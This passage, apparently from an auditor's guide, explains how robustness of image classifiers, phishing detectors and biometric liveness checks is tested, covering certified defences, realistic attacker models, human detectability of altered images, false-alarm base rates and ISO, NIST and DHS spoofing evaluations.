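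In practice the developer has to estimate p. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to calculate a cautious lower limit for p. They allowed at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong, so up to about ten certificates in 10,000 could be false. Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a graphics card of the time. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. For ImageNet, they certified a sample of 500 images. Newer hardware is faster, but the method still needs a very large number of runs per image.

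The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the radius cannot exceed about four times σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a model with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

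These percentages are certified accuracy, the share of images for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper limit. If a certificate covered 6,100 of the 10,000 images in the earlier example, with the same budget, the true robust accuracy would lie between 61% and 70%. A better attack or a better proof could narrow that range.

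### Proof by formal verification

Formal verification is meant to produce a mathematical proof, while smoothing gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to select formal methods and apply them to neural networks. The tester describes the network as a mathematical model, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and uses a formal method to try to prove it. The result can be a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

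Methods that work with approximate ranges often give inconclusive results. Such a method passes the range of values that each pixel could take through the network, instead of a single image, and calculates the range of possible outputs at every layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the network's answer.

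The ranges tend to become wider than they should be. Suppose an input a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one layer calculates 2a, and the next subtracts a. The true result is a, so it also lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A method that treats 2a and a as unrelated subtracts the largest a from the smallest 2a, and the smallest a from the largest 2a, which gives a range from 0.2 to 0.8. If the result is required to stay above 0.3, the network meets the requirement, but this method cannot prove it. In a network with many layers, the errors can build up until the ranges are too wide to be useful.

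Developers can train a network so that its ranges stay narrow, but this can greatly reduce accuracy. A network trained this way with CROWN-IBP had a clean accuracy of 35.94% in Jung and Szyller's tests. Other methods are exact and always determine whether a harmful change exists, but they need far more computation. In 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, nobody had shown an exact method to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network calculates. Even networks of that size needed a kind of training that limited what they could learn. The 2023 standard says that formal methods can be applied to all types of neural network but may be hard to scale.

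### What does a certificate cover?

A certificate normally applies to one input. ISO/IEC calls this a local property and gives the example of a car photograph that must keep its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees. A proof for one photograph does not cover any other. A global property holds for every possible input, which would be much more useful to an auditor, but somebody has to define which inputs are valid. ISO/IEC considers this feasible for a system that prevents aircraft collisions, where each input has a clear meaning, such as a distance or a speed. It is much harder for images, because a single pixel value means nothing by itself.

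Smoothing can partly get around this by certifying each new input as it arrives. If the system certifies an image with a radius larger than any change the attacker could have made, the unaltered original, which the system never receives, would have gotten the same answer. But certification takes 100,000 runs per image, so few operators would do it routinely. A prediction without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies in Cohen and colleagues' tests. With so few copies, though, the system declined to answer for 12% of ordinary ImageNet images because the vote was too close. An attacker may be able to force it to decline more often, even with changes smaller than the certified radius. If a product has to sort every scan, an auditor would need to know what happens to the scans that get no answer.

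The type of change matters as much as its size. The radius of 0.64 in the car example covers a change of 163 brightness levels to one colour value, or of less than half a level to all 150,528 values in an ImageNet-sized picture. RobustBench's ImageNet attackers may change every value by four levels, a total change of up to about 6.1. So the certificate does not cover most of what the benchmark attack can do, let alone a sticker or a new camera angle. Formal methods can deal with some other changes, such as the rotation in the standard's example, but only if somebody can describe them mathematically.

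A certificate also covers only the software that was certified. If a provider certifies the voting system but ships the underlying classifier without the noise and the vote, the certificate does not apply to the product. Jung and Szyller cite work by Jia and Rinard (2021) showing that rounding in computer arithmetic can break a certified guarantee, and that an attacker can exploit this. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical testing notes that moving a network to different hardware can change its numerical accuracy and therefore its robustness, and recommends retesting it afterward. ISO members have finished voting on the draft, but ISO/IEC still lists it as under development.

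### Planting mislabelled images

In the canary audit from the opening section, Jung and Szyller reported a recovery rate of 91.10% for mislabelled training images and a success rate of 36.82% for ordinary attacks. The first is how often a change to the image corrected an error the model had learned, and the second is how often a change made the model misclassify a test image it had classified correctly. In the main experiment, the researchers planted 500 canaries, 1% of the training set. They chose images that an earlier model easily confused, because these were likely to be fragile, and falsely labelled each one with that model's second choice. The new model learned the false label for 337 of them. A change of up to 8/255 brought 307 of these back to the correct label, which is 91.10% of the 337 but 61.4% of all 500.

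A control makes the gap look less alarming. For each canary, the researchers picked an ordinary training image from the same class that was about equally easy to confuse, and left its label unchanged. The trained model still gave 119 of these 500 images the earlier model's second choice. When the researchers attacked those 119, all but one (99.16%) returned to the correct label, so a recovery rate above 90% is not unique to planted images. Jung and Szyller conclude that fragile images already exist in the training data and that planting false labels makes the fragile state easier to observe. This is plausible, but an attacker gains nothing from correcting an error, so the canary rate is only indirect evidence of how easily an attacker could cause one.

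The comparison between defences may be more informative. Models trained with three different defences had similar robust accuracy, between about 50% and 53%, but their canary recovery rates were 91.10%, 88.59% and 64.29%. The third defence may have fewer weak spots, or its model may have learned the false labels more firmly, since it had learned 98% of them. In a separate experiment, the recovery rate fell from 65.60% to 35.88% when the researchers showed the model ten copies of each canary instead of one.

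They also tried the method on two certified defences, randomized smoothing and CROWN-IBP. No attack broke a certificate. With smoothing, however, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images but only 0.061 for canaries, and some canaries had no guarantee. An average radius can therefore hide inputs with almost no protection. This finding does not depend on comparing two different kinds of success rate.

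Because the method requires retraining, it suits providers better than outside auditors. Testing 500 canaries took 36 seconds, but training the standard model took about 80 minutes, and large commercial models would take far longer. A provider could use canaries to compare training methods during development, but the results would apply to a specially trained copy, not the version customers use.

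### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are good for comparing models. When two models are tested on the same images with the same attack and budget, a large difference in their scores probably reflects a real difference in how well they resist that attack. RobustBench also publishes the code and more than 80 of the models, so outsiders can repeat the tests and look for mistakes. This openness helped researchers discover that many defences did not work, which they might not have learned from the developers' own results.

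A provider of scan-sorting software could use the same approach internally, keeping a fixed set of scans and attacks and running them on every new version. A sudden fall in robust accuracy would be a good reason to delay the release, even if the attacks differ from those a real fraudster would use. But the provider should not tune the product to that fixed set. RobustBench's maintainers worry that models will be tuned to AutoAttack in the same way, which is one reason they invite others to try to break the top-ranked models.

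## Which attacks are realistic, and how is "hard to detect" measured?

The attacker in a robustness benchmark is given a random image, usually knows everything about the model, and may change every pixel slightly. Most people who try to deceive a deployed system know less about it, but they can often choose or build their own input, and no perturbation budget limits them.

| | Typical benchmark attacker | Typical real attacker |
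|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Has the whole model, including its parameters | Sees some outputs and may guess which published model the product builds on |
| Queries | As many as computing time allows | Few, because the operator may block the account |
| Control over the input | Starts from a given image and stays within the budget | Can use any input that serves the purpose, but may be unable to edit the file that the model receives |
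| Cost | Computing time | Money, skill, working hours and the risk of arrest |
| Success | A wrong label | A payment, a way into a building or a delivered message |

### Do real attackers need subtle changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defences did not address any specific security problem. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have over the input:

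- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker has to alter a given input so that nobody can tell it from the original.
- **Content-preserving change.** The alteration may be obvious as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind.
- **Non-suspicious input.** Anything that looks genuine will do. A banned visitor can wear any disguise that the guards take for an ordinary face.
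- **Content-constrained input.** The input only has to carry a payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email or a working piece of malware.
- **Unconstrained input.** A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything, since nobody is watching.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only by making an indistinguishable change to the input, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but the attacker can usually use a cruder method instead. Many papers had given the example of a self-driving car that misreads a slightly altered stop sign. A person who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no expertise and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, so tests on whole cars are more useful here than tests on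 sign classifiers.

An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the system gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack and point out that a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes the attack easier. The usual attack success rate excludes these errors. In the earlier example, the model misclassified 600 of the 10,000 clean images, so an attacker who could choose among them would already have 600 that work.

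Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with his colleagues on this point in a separate subsection. He thought that the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. This seems right for organised fraud, where a reliable method is more useful than a few lucky finds. He also thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present, or that one never is.

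### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied data from a security company's deployed phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake login pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, which used 28 of these pages in an experiment, mentions blurred logos and background patterns.

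This is good evidence that crude methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it excluded any page that the detector confidently accepted as genuine.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's layered spam detection. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The verdict combines the results of several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell what worked. An attack success rate measured on the bottom layer alone would overstate the chance of getting spam through.

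Query counts are also a poor measure of the effort and money an attack takes. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last. Both teams relied on their own knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three reported a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

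*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against software that detects intruders in network traffic, because outsiders cannot see the model's gradients or query it freely. The features the software measures also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change one at will. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns altered inputs, while practitioners worry more about poisoned training data and stolen models.

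### When is a defence worth its cost?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the argument into a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then do equal harm when

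z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the defence is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. Bunzel reports an average accuracy loss of 8.52 points on ImageNet. For a model with 90% accuracy, attacks would have to make up about 9.5% of inputs to justify that loss.

The assumption that attacks and ordinary errors cost the same matters most. Raff and colleagues accept that a fraudulent loan may cost far more than an honest mistake, because the money disappears abroad. If a successful attack cost 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even share in the same example would fall from 9.5% to about 0.1%. An auditor should therefore ask a provider how frequent and how costly it assumes attacks are.

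Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks, which require full knowledge of the system, impractical against most companies, but they consider attacks with partial or no inside knowledge realistic. They cite work in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. They also note that someone able to alter a medical scan unnoticed could more easily alter the patient's record. This is a fair challenge to the opening hospital example, in which the attacker can edit image files before they reach the scan-sorting system. The hospital would need to explain why someone with that access would attack the AI instead of changing the record.

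### The case for worst-case tests

The main reply is that a test has to cover attackers who have not appeared yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* concludes that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A product may stay in service for years, during which its model may leak or someone may turn a difficult attack into a simple tool. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) predicts that the risk will grow as companies put models into systems that people have a reason to manipulate. Raff and colleagues agree about the long term. They write that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in if companies improve only their conventional security.

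Gradients may also matter less than the slogan about real attackers suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would search in much the same way, but would pick candidate changes at random and keep the best. On that assumption, gradients save the attacker effort but don't create a different kind of threat. A white-box test can then find weaknesses that a patient outsider might also find, although it can't show how long that would take.

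Tests against a realistic attacker are the better basis for an audit's acceptance criterion, while tests against a worst-case attacker show how much protection would remain if the model's details became public. White-box results deserve more weight when customers receive a copy of the software and can reverse-engineer it.

### Why a small change may be visible and a large one hidden

Perturbation budgets measure numerical differences between pixels. Shifting a page of black text sideways by one pixel turns many pixels along the edges of the letters from black to white, the largest change a pixel can undergo, yet a reader sees the same page. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives slight rotation as another example, and notes that removing a few important edges can alter what people see while changing the pixel values very little.

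Researchers often adopted these measures out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used them. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and about a fifth assumed without evidence that the measures matched human perception. None of the measures matched human perception in the paper's own experiment.

Software that compares images in more complex ways has had mixed results. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS, a measure based on a neural network, was quite good at tracking how noticeable the paper's attacks were. But *SCOOTER* tried 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, and even the most consistent one rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings. *SCOOTER*'s attacks recolour or redraw images, which may partly explain the disagreement. Automatic scores can help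 researchers choose which attacks to show people, but they are not reliable enough to replace people's ratings.

### What do people notice?

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people judged photographs of birds. Each participant saw ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others attacked with per-pixel changes of up to 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People spotted over 80% of the altered pictures at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, but did poorly at the smallest limits. Yet in the paper's tests, attacks limited to 1/255 cut an ordinary model's accuracy from 73.72% to 0.15%. An attacker would therefore have no reason to make visible changes to fool an undefended model. A defence can help by forcing the attacker to make larger changes, which people are more likely to see.

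The same budget can give very different results with another attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who viewed 25 altered and 25 unaltered images identified 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They made more mistakes about the unaltered images in the 8/255 round, so some of their answers were probably guesses. In a second experiment, ten people picked the 20 most altered images out of 40. All 40 were altered, so the average detection rate had to be 50%. The rates for the four attacks, from about 30% to 84%, show which attacks were easier to notice than others, but not how often people would notice them in ordinary use.

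Patches, which change one area of a picture, vary even more. *IAP* (2025) showed 28 people with a machine-learning background pairs of images, one altered and one clean. They picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs for a new method designed to hide the patch, and in 94.5% for an older method.

*SCOOTER* is the most careful of these studies. Its 346 participants passed tests of colour vision and comprehension, then rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). *SCOOTER* uses an equivalence test, which requires researchers to show that the average ratings of altered and real images differ by less than a fixed margin, here 0.2. Failing to find a difference would not prove that the images look alike, because the study might have been too small to detect one. None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test.

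| Attack | Success against the model | Average rating of altered images | Average rating of real images | Altered images flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |

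The attack that fooled the model most often was also the easiest to see, while the one that people found hardest to see rarely fooled the model. Providers and researchers should therefore measure success rate and stealth on the same altered images, because combining one attack's success rate with another's stealth would describe a threat that neither attack poses.

The earlier paper *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about cAdv, which recolours parts of a picture. It had 598 online workers choose the more realistic of two images after seeing the pair for three seconds. They chose the altered one 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *SCOOTER*'s participants had no three-second limit, and its attacks had to beat a defended model, which may have required stronger colours. Stealth therefore depends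 on the viewing conditions and the model under attack, so an auditor can't apply a paper's stealth rating to a different product.

### Noticing in context

Most of these participants knew they were looking for alterations. In real use, people have other work to do and judge whether an input makes sense for the task. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* told its 470 participants to look for phishing, but not for any particular alteration. Half judged ordinary phishing pages and half judged phishing pages altered to get past a detector. Both groups also judged genuine pages.

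People recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages. They did about as well when the researchers had replaced the background (50%), added small images at the bottom (53%) or made the password visible (56%), but they recognised 85% of the pages with added typing errors. Replacing the background changed the look of a page far more than typing errors did, but backgrounds vary widely across web pages, and only 4% of the analysed comments on those pages mentioned it. People recognised 63% of the pages that real phishers had made and that had got past a commercial detector.

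These results are useful because they include a comparison with ordinary phishing. People miss half of ordinary phishing pages, so a 50% detection rate for the attack pages means that the attack makes them no easier to spot. Similarly, a tester should compare how recruiters react to a CV with and without hidden text.

People may also be slightly susceptible to the same changes as machines. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In three experiments with 389, 396 and 389 participants, people chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. This is far from making someone mistake one object for another, but it is a reason not to treat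 a human check as completely independent of the model's mistakes.

### Three observers

Anyone who claims that an attack is hard to detect should say who or what was supposed to detect it. The person using the system, an automatic detector and someone who reads the logs later have different information and amounts of time, so detectability should be measured separately for each.

**The person at the point of use** may be a border guard, a radiographer or a recruiter. A suitable measure is the share of altered inputs that they report during normal work, alongside the share of unaltered inputs that they report by mistake. The second figure is needed because someone who reported every input would catch every altered one. Warning participants about an attack will probably raise the detection rate, so a study that warns them is likely to overestimate protection.

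**An automatic detector** examines every input and flags those that appear manipulated. Its basic measures are the detection rate, the share of manipulated inputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate inputs it flags. The tester should also use an adaptive attack designed to get past both the detector and the main model. Gilmer and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner defeated many published detectors.

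**A reviewer reading logs** has more time and can look for patterns across many inputs, such as one account sending hundreds of similar pictures. The measures are the share of attacks found within a set period and the time until discovery. Both depend on what the system stores. In an image-scaling attack, the model acts on a shrunken version of the picture, so a reviewer will see only the harmless full-size version if the log keeps nothing else.

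### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system receives one million inputs a day, ten of them manipulated. A detector catches 90% of manipulated inputs and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. Each day it flags nine attacks and about 10,000 legitimate inputs, so about one in 1,100 of the alarms staff receive is real.

The general formula uses the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate b, which is the share of all inputs that are manipulated:

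share of alarms that are real = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

At one minute per alarm, checking a day's alarms would take 167 hours, enough work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Those people would soon expect every alarm to be false, and might miss some of the nine real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The detector classifies 99% of the inputs correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of them correctly. An auditor should ask for the false-alarm rate on the system's own traffic and the expected number of alarms per day. At a company with 200 job applicants a month, the same 1% false-alarm rate would mean two false alarms a month, which a recruiter could easily check.

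In *SCOOTER*, GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, failed to rate 4.2% of unaltered images as real. If a system treated all of those as suspicious, a million legitimate images would produce about 42,000 false alarms. Checking a million images would have cost about $1,655 at June 2025 prices. Newer models may do better, but they would have to cut false alarms several thousandfold to be useful where only ten images in a million are attacks.

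Random checks avoid some of these difficulties. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully relabelling a random sample of past inputs and comparing the new labels with the system's decisions. The reviewer only needs to recognise that a decision was wrong, even if the manipulation isn't visible. If a sample of 3,000 contains no attacks, attacks probably make up less than 0.1% of all inputs, which in the example could still mean up to 1,000 a day. If the year's total were 3,650 attacks, a daily sample of 3,000 would include about eleven of them. Random checks can therefore rule out frequent attacks but will miss most rare ones.

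### How many attacks are on record?

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They use "adversarial example" in its narrow research sense. Gilmer and colleagues define it more broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Under that definition, spam and many phishing pages also count, and incidents happen every day.

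Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Several were academic demonstrations, such as a printed patch on a hat that interfered with face recognition. In others, outsiders found a weakness in a product, such as the antivirus software Cylance or a Proofpoint spam filter, and told the company. Criminals are known to have profited by deceiving a deployed model in only one case, the Chinese tax fraud. Raff and colleagues say the fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass the face check, and put the loss at $77 million.

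The eight cases became public in 2021 or earlier, so they reveal little about recent attacks. The record is also biased towards attacks that somebody noticed. A bank that loses money to a manipulated document may record it as ordinary fraud, and a company that discovers an attack on its model has reasons to keep quiet. Asked whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." An auditor who finds no reported incidents for a product should therefore check whether its operator had any means of detecting an attack.

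## How are face recognition and identity checks tested against disguises and fakes?

The Chinese tax fraudsters deceived a face check. Laboratories routinely test biometric systems with deceptive inputs, and an international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, has existed since 2017. The current edition is ISO's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023).

The standard covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows a biometric sensor a fake or a disguise, such as a photograph or a mask. It calls attackers who try to pass for somebody else impostors, and those who try to avoid recognition concealers. Presentation attack detection, which companies often call liveness detection, is meant to catch both. It works alongside the matcher, the model that decides whether two faces belong to the same person.

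### A test, step by step

The laboratory first decides whether to test the detection software alone, the unit that captures the image, or the full system including the matcher. It then chooses the attack types, which ISO calls species. Fakes made in the same way belong to one species, even if they copy different faces or fingerprints. The laboratory prepares several fakes of each type, because some turn out better than others and some faces may be easier to imitate.

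Testers present each fake repeatedly and record how often the software takes it for a genuine person. They also have volunteers use the system normally and count how many it wrongly rejects. This gives two error rates:

APCER = fakes of one type accepted as genuine / all attempts with that type

BPCER = genuine presentations rejected as attacks / all genuine presentations

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) measures security, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) measures inconvenience to honest users. The software usually gives each image a score and compares it with a threshold. A provider can lower one rate by moving the threshold, but the other will rise.

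Suppose a laboratory tries three types of fake 150 times each. The numbers are invented.

| Attack type | Attempts | Accepted | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| C | 150 | 18 | 12% |
| All three together | 450 | 21 | 4.7% (not an APCER) |

The average of 4.7% is misleading because an attacker who knows about type C will use only that type. The average also depends on which attack types the laboratory tests. Adding three that never worked would lower it to 2.3% without any change to the product. ISO therefore defines APCER separately for each attack type.

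ISO gives a more extreme example with ten types of fake. One system detects 90% of all attacks but misses every fake of the tenth type, while another detects 85% of the fakes of each type. The second is safer if attackers can find out about the tenth type, but the first is safer if something prevents them from using that type.

The standard also defines a rate for the most successful attack type within a given "attack potential", which covers the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. If types A and B were cheap and type C needed an expert, the laboratory could report 2% for attackers with few resources and 12% for well-equipped ones.

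### From the detector to the full system

A fake that gets past the detector may still fail because it doesn't look enough like the victim. The 2023 edition therefore has a separate measure, IAPAR, for full systems that verify identity. It is the share of impostor attacks of one type that end in acceptance. If only 5 of the 18 successful type C fakes also matched the victim's face, the IAPAR would be 3.3%. Some companies use another name for it, such as IAPMR in VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*.

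The 2023 edition added a combined measure, RIAPAR, which is the IAPAR plus the share of genuine users that the full system rejects. Including those rejections makes it harder for a provider to get a good score by rejecting nearly everyone. If the system rejected 4% of genuine users, its RIAPAR for type C would be 7.3%.

These rates don't predict how often fraud will succeed in practice. ISO warns that an APCER above zero proves only that a fake of that type can work, and that another tester may get a higher or lower rate. Testing every type of fake isn't feasible either. For fingerprints, ISO estimates that known materials allow tens of thousands of types, so a proper statistical analysis would need hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results still wouldn't apply to new materials.

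### NIST's test of detection software

In early 2023, NIST invited developers worldwide to submit software that looks for fakes in ordinary photos and videos. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 algorithms from 45 developers. NIST ran the algorithms on its own computers, using about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones that the developers had never seen. All 82 looked for impersonation, and 27 also looked for evasion, NIST's term for avoiding recognition.

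The table shows the lowest APCER that any algorithm achieved on still images when its threshold allowed it to reject 1% of genuine images.

| Attack type | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the edges and hands | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
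| Undisclosed type 2 | Not tested | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | Not tested | 5.2% |

No single product achieved all of these results, because different algorithms came first for different types of attack. Only a small share of the 82 algorithms did notably well. Combining the scores of four of the more accurate ones beat the best single algorithm for every type of impersonation, so a buyer might gain from using more than one.

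Zooming in made every algorithm worse, some much worse. This suggests they partly relied on the edge of a tablet or the hands holding it, which an attacker may be able to keep out of the picture.

The best impersonation detector missed 13% of fakes of undisclosed type 4 while rejecting 1% of genuine images. Reducing the misses to 1% would have meant rejecting at least 20% of genuine images. A bank might accept that many false rejections for large transfers, but an airport could not accept them at its gates.

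NIST named only the attack types that several developers detected well. It kept the others secret to discourage developers from tuning their software to them. That is sensible for a repeated test, but buyers learn that a serious weakness exists without learning what it is. All the types tested were already publicly known, so the results give little indication of how well the software would detect new ones.

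The test also left out systems that use special sensors, such as infrared, and active systems, which ask the user to do something like blink or turn their head. NIST tested only passive systems, which just examine the image.

### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested both active and passive systems for remote identity checks, in which people prove who they are using a phone. It published the results without company names. The first round tested six active and 15 passive systems with about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks, according to *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, an article from the trade news site Biometric Update. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system missed 88% of the screens and printouts, while the median system missed 2%.

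Honest users often had more trouble with the checks than attackers did. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the department wanted both error rates below 3%, but every active system exceeded that limit for genuine users, with rejection rates from 3.5% to 58.6%. Active systems made errors on 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of older people. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the limit for genuine users, but the department tested them on photos that volunteers had taken earlier, in good light and with staff supervising.

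The next round covered six active and 12 passive systems. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one passive system, Paravision's, met the threshold for stopping attacks. It missed 1.7% of them and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Idemia's active system also met every threshold, missing 3.3% of attacks (its APCER) and rejecting 4.8% of genuine users (its BPCER). Both of Idemia's error rates would have failed the first round's 3% limits, so an auditor who reads that a product "passed" needs to know which limits applied.

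The department also grouped the fakes into classes, with class A the simplest and class C among the most sophisticated. The company Aware announced that its passive system had blocked every class C attack in the second round, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. But only one passive system met the attack threshold, and it was not Aware's, so Aware's system presumably missed too many of the simpler fakes. A test therefore needs to include easy fakes as well as difficult ones.

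### Low light and a different phone

Most people who verify their identity by phone have no staff to help them. To find out how much this matters, Howard, Plesh and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems, eight of them already in use, in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026). They collected photos of 634 volunteers on three phones under three sets of conditions. The companies had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users.

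| Conditions | Systems that rejected under 3% on every phone | Predicted BPCER of a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff help | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Automatic selfie app, without help | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Near darkness, with staff help | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Some failure rates for particular phones and lighting conditions were much higher than the averages. One system rejected almost nobody in office light, but in near darkness it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14, 38% using a Google Pixel 7 and 4% using a Samsung Galaxy S22. Another rejected 44% of Galaxy S22 users even in office light. Performance varied almost as much between phones as between companies.

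The effect of the selfie app is less certain than the effect of darkness. The app's photos also had warmer light that came more from the front, so the absence of staff may not explain the whole difference.

Howard and colleagues did not test fakes, so their results don't directly show how lighting affects security. The researchers do point out an indirect risk. If a system turns away too many customers, its operator may loosen the threshold, and the system will then miss more fakes even in good light. An auditor should therefore compare the threshold in use with the one the laboratory tested.

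The study also affects how to read NIST's figures, which assume a threshold that rejects exactly 1% of genuine images. NIST could find that threshold afterwards from its test data, but an operator has to choose one beforehand. Most of these companies missed the 1% target in at least some conditions.

### False video that bypasses the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false image or video directly into the system. Ngan and colleagues note that on personal devices, software can't easily distinguish a virtual camera from a real one. The Chinese tax fraud was probably an injection attack, because it was described as a camera hijack.

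Better detection of fakes may encourage injection. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, explained that good systems easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, so a perfect score under it is not evidence that a system can resist injection.

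Europe has a separate technical specification for detecting biometric data injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, which has a lower status than a full European standard. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) was approved for provisional use in October 2024, initially for three years, with a review after two years to decide whether it should become a standard. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition, includes guidance on detection systems, reducing the risk and writing a test plan. The tests also include genuine users.

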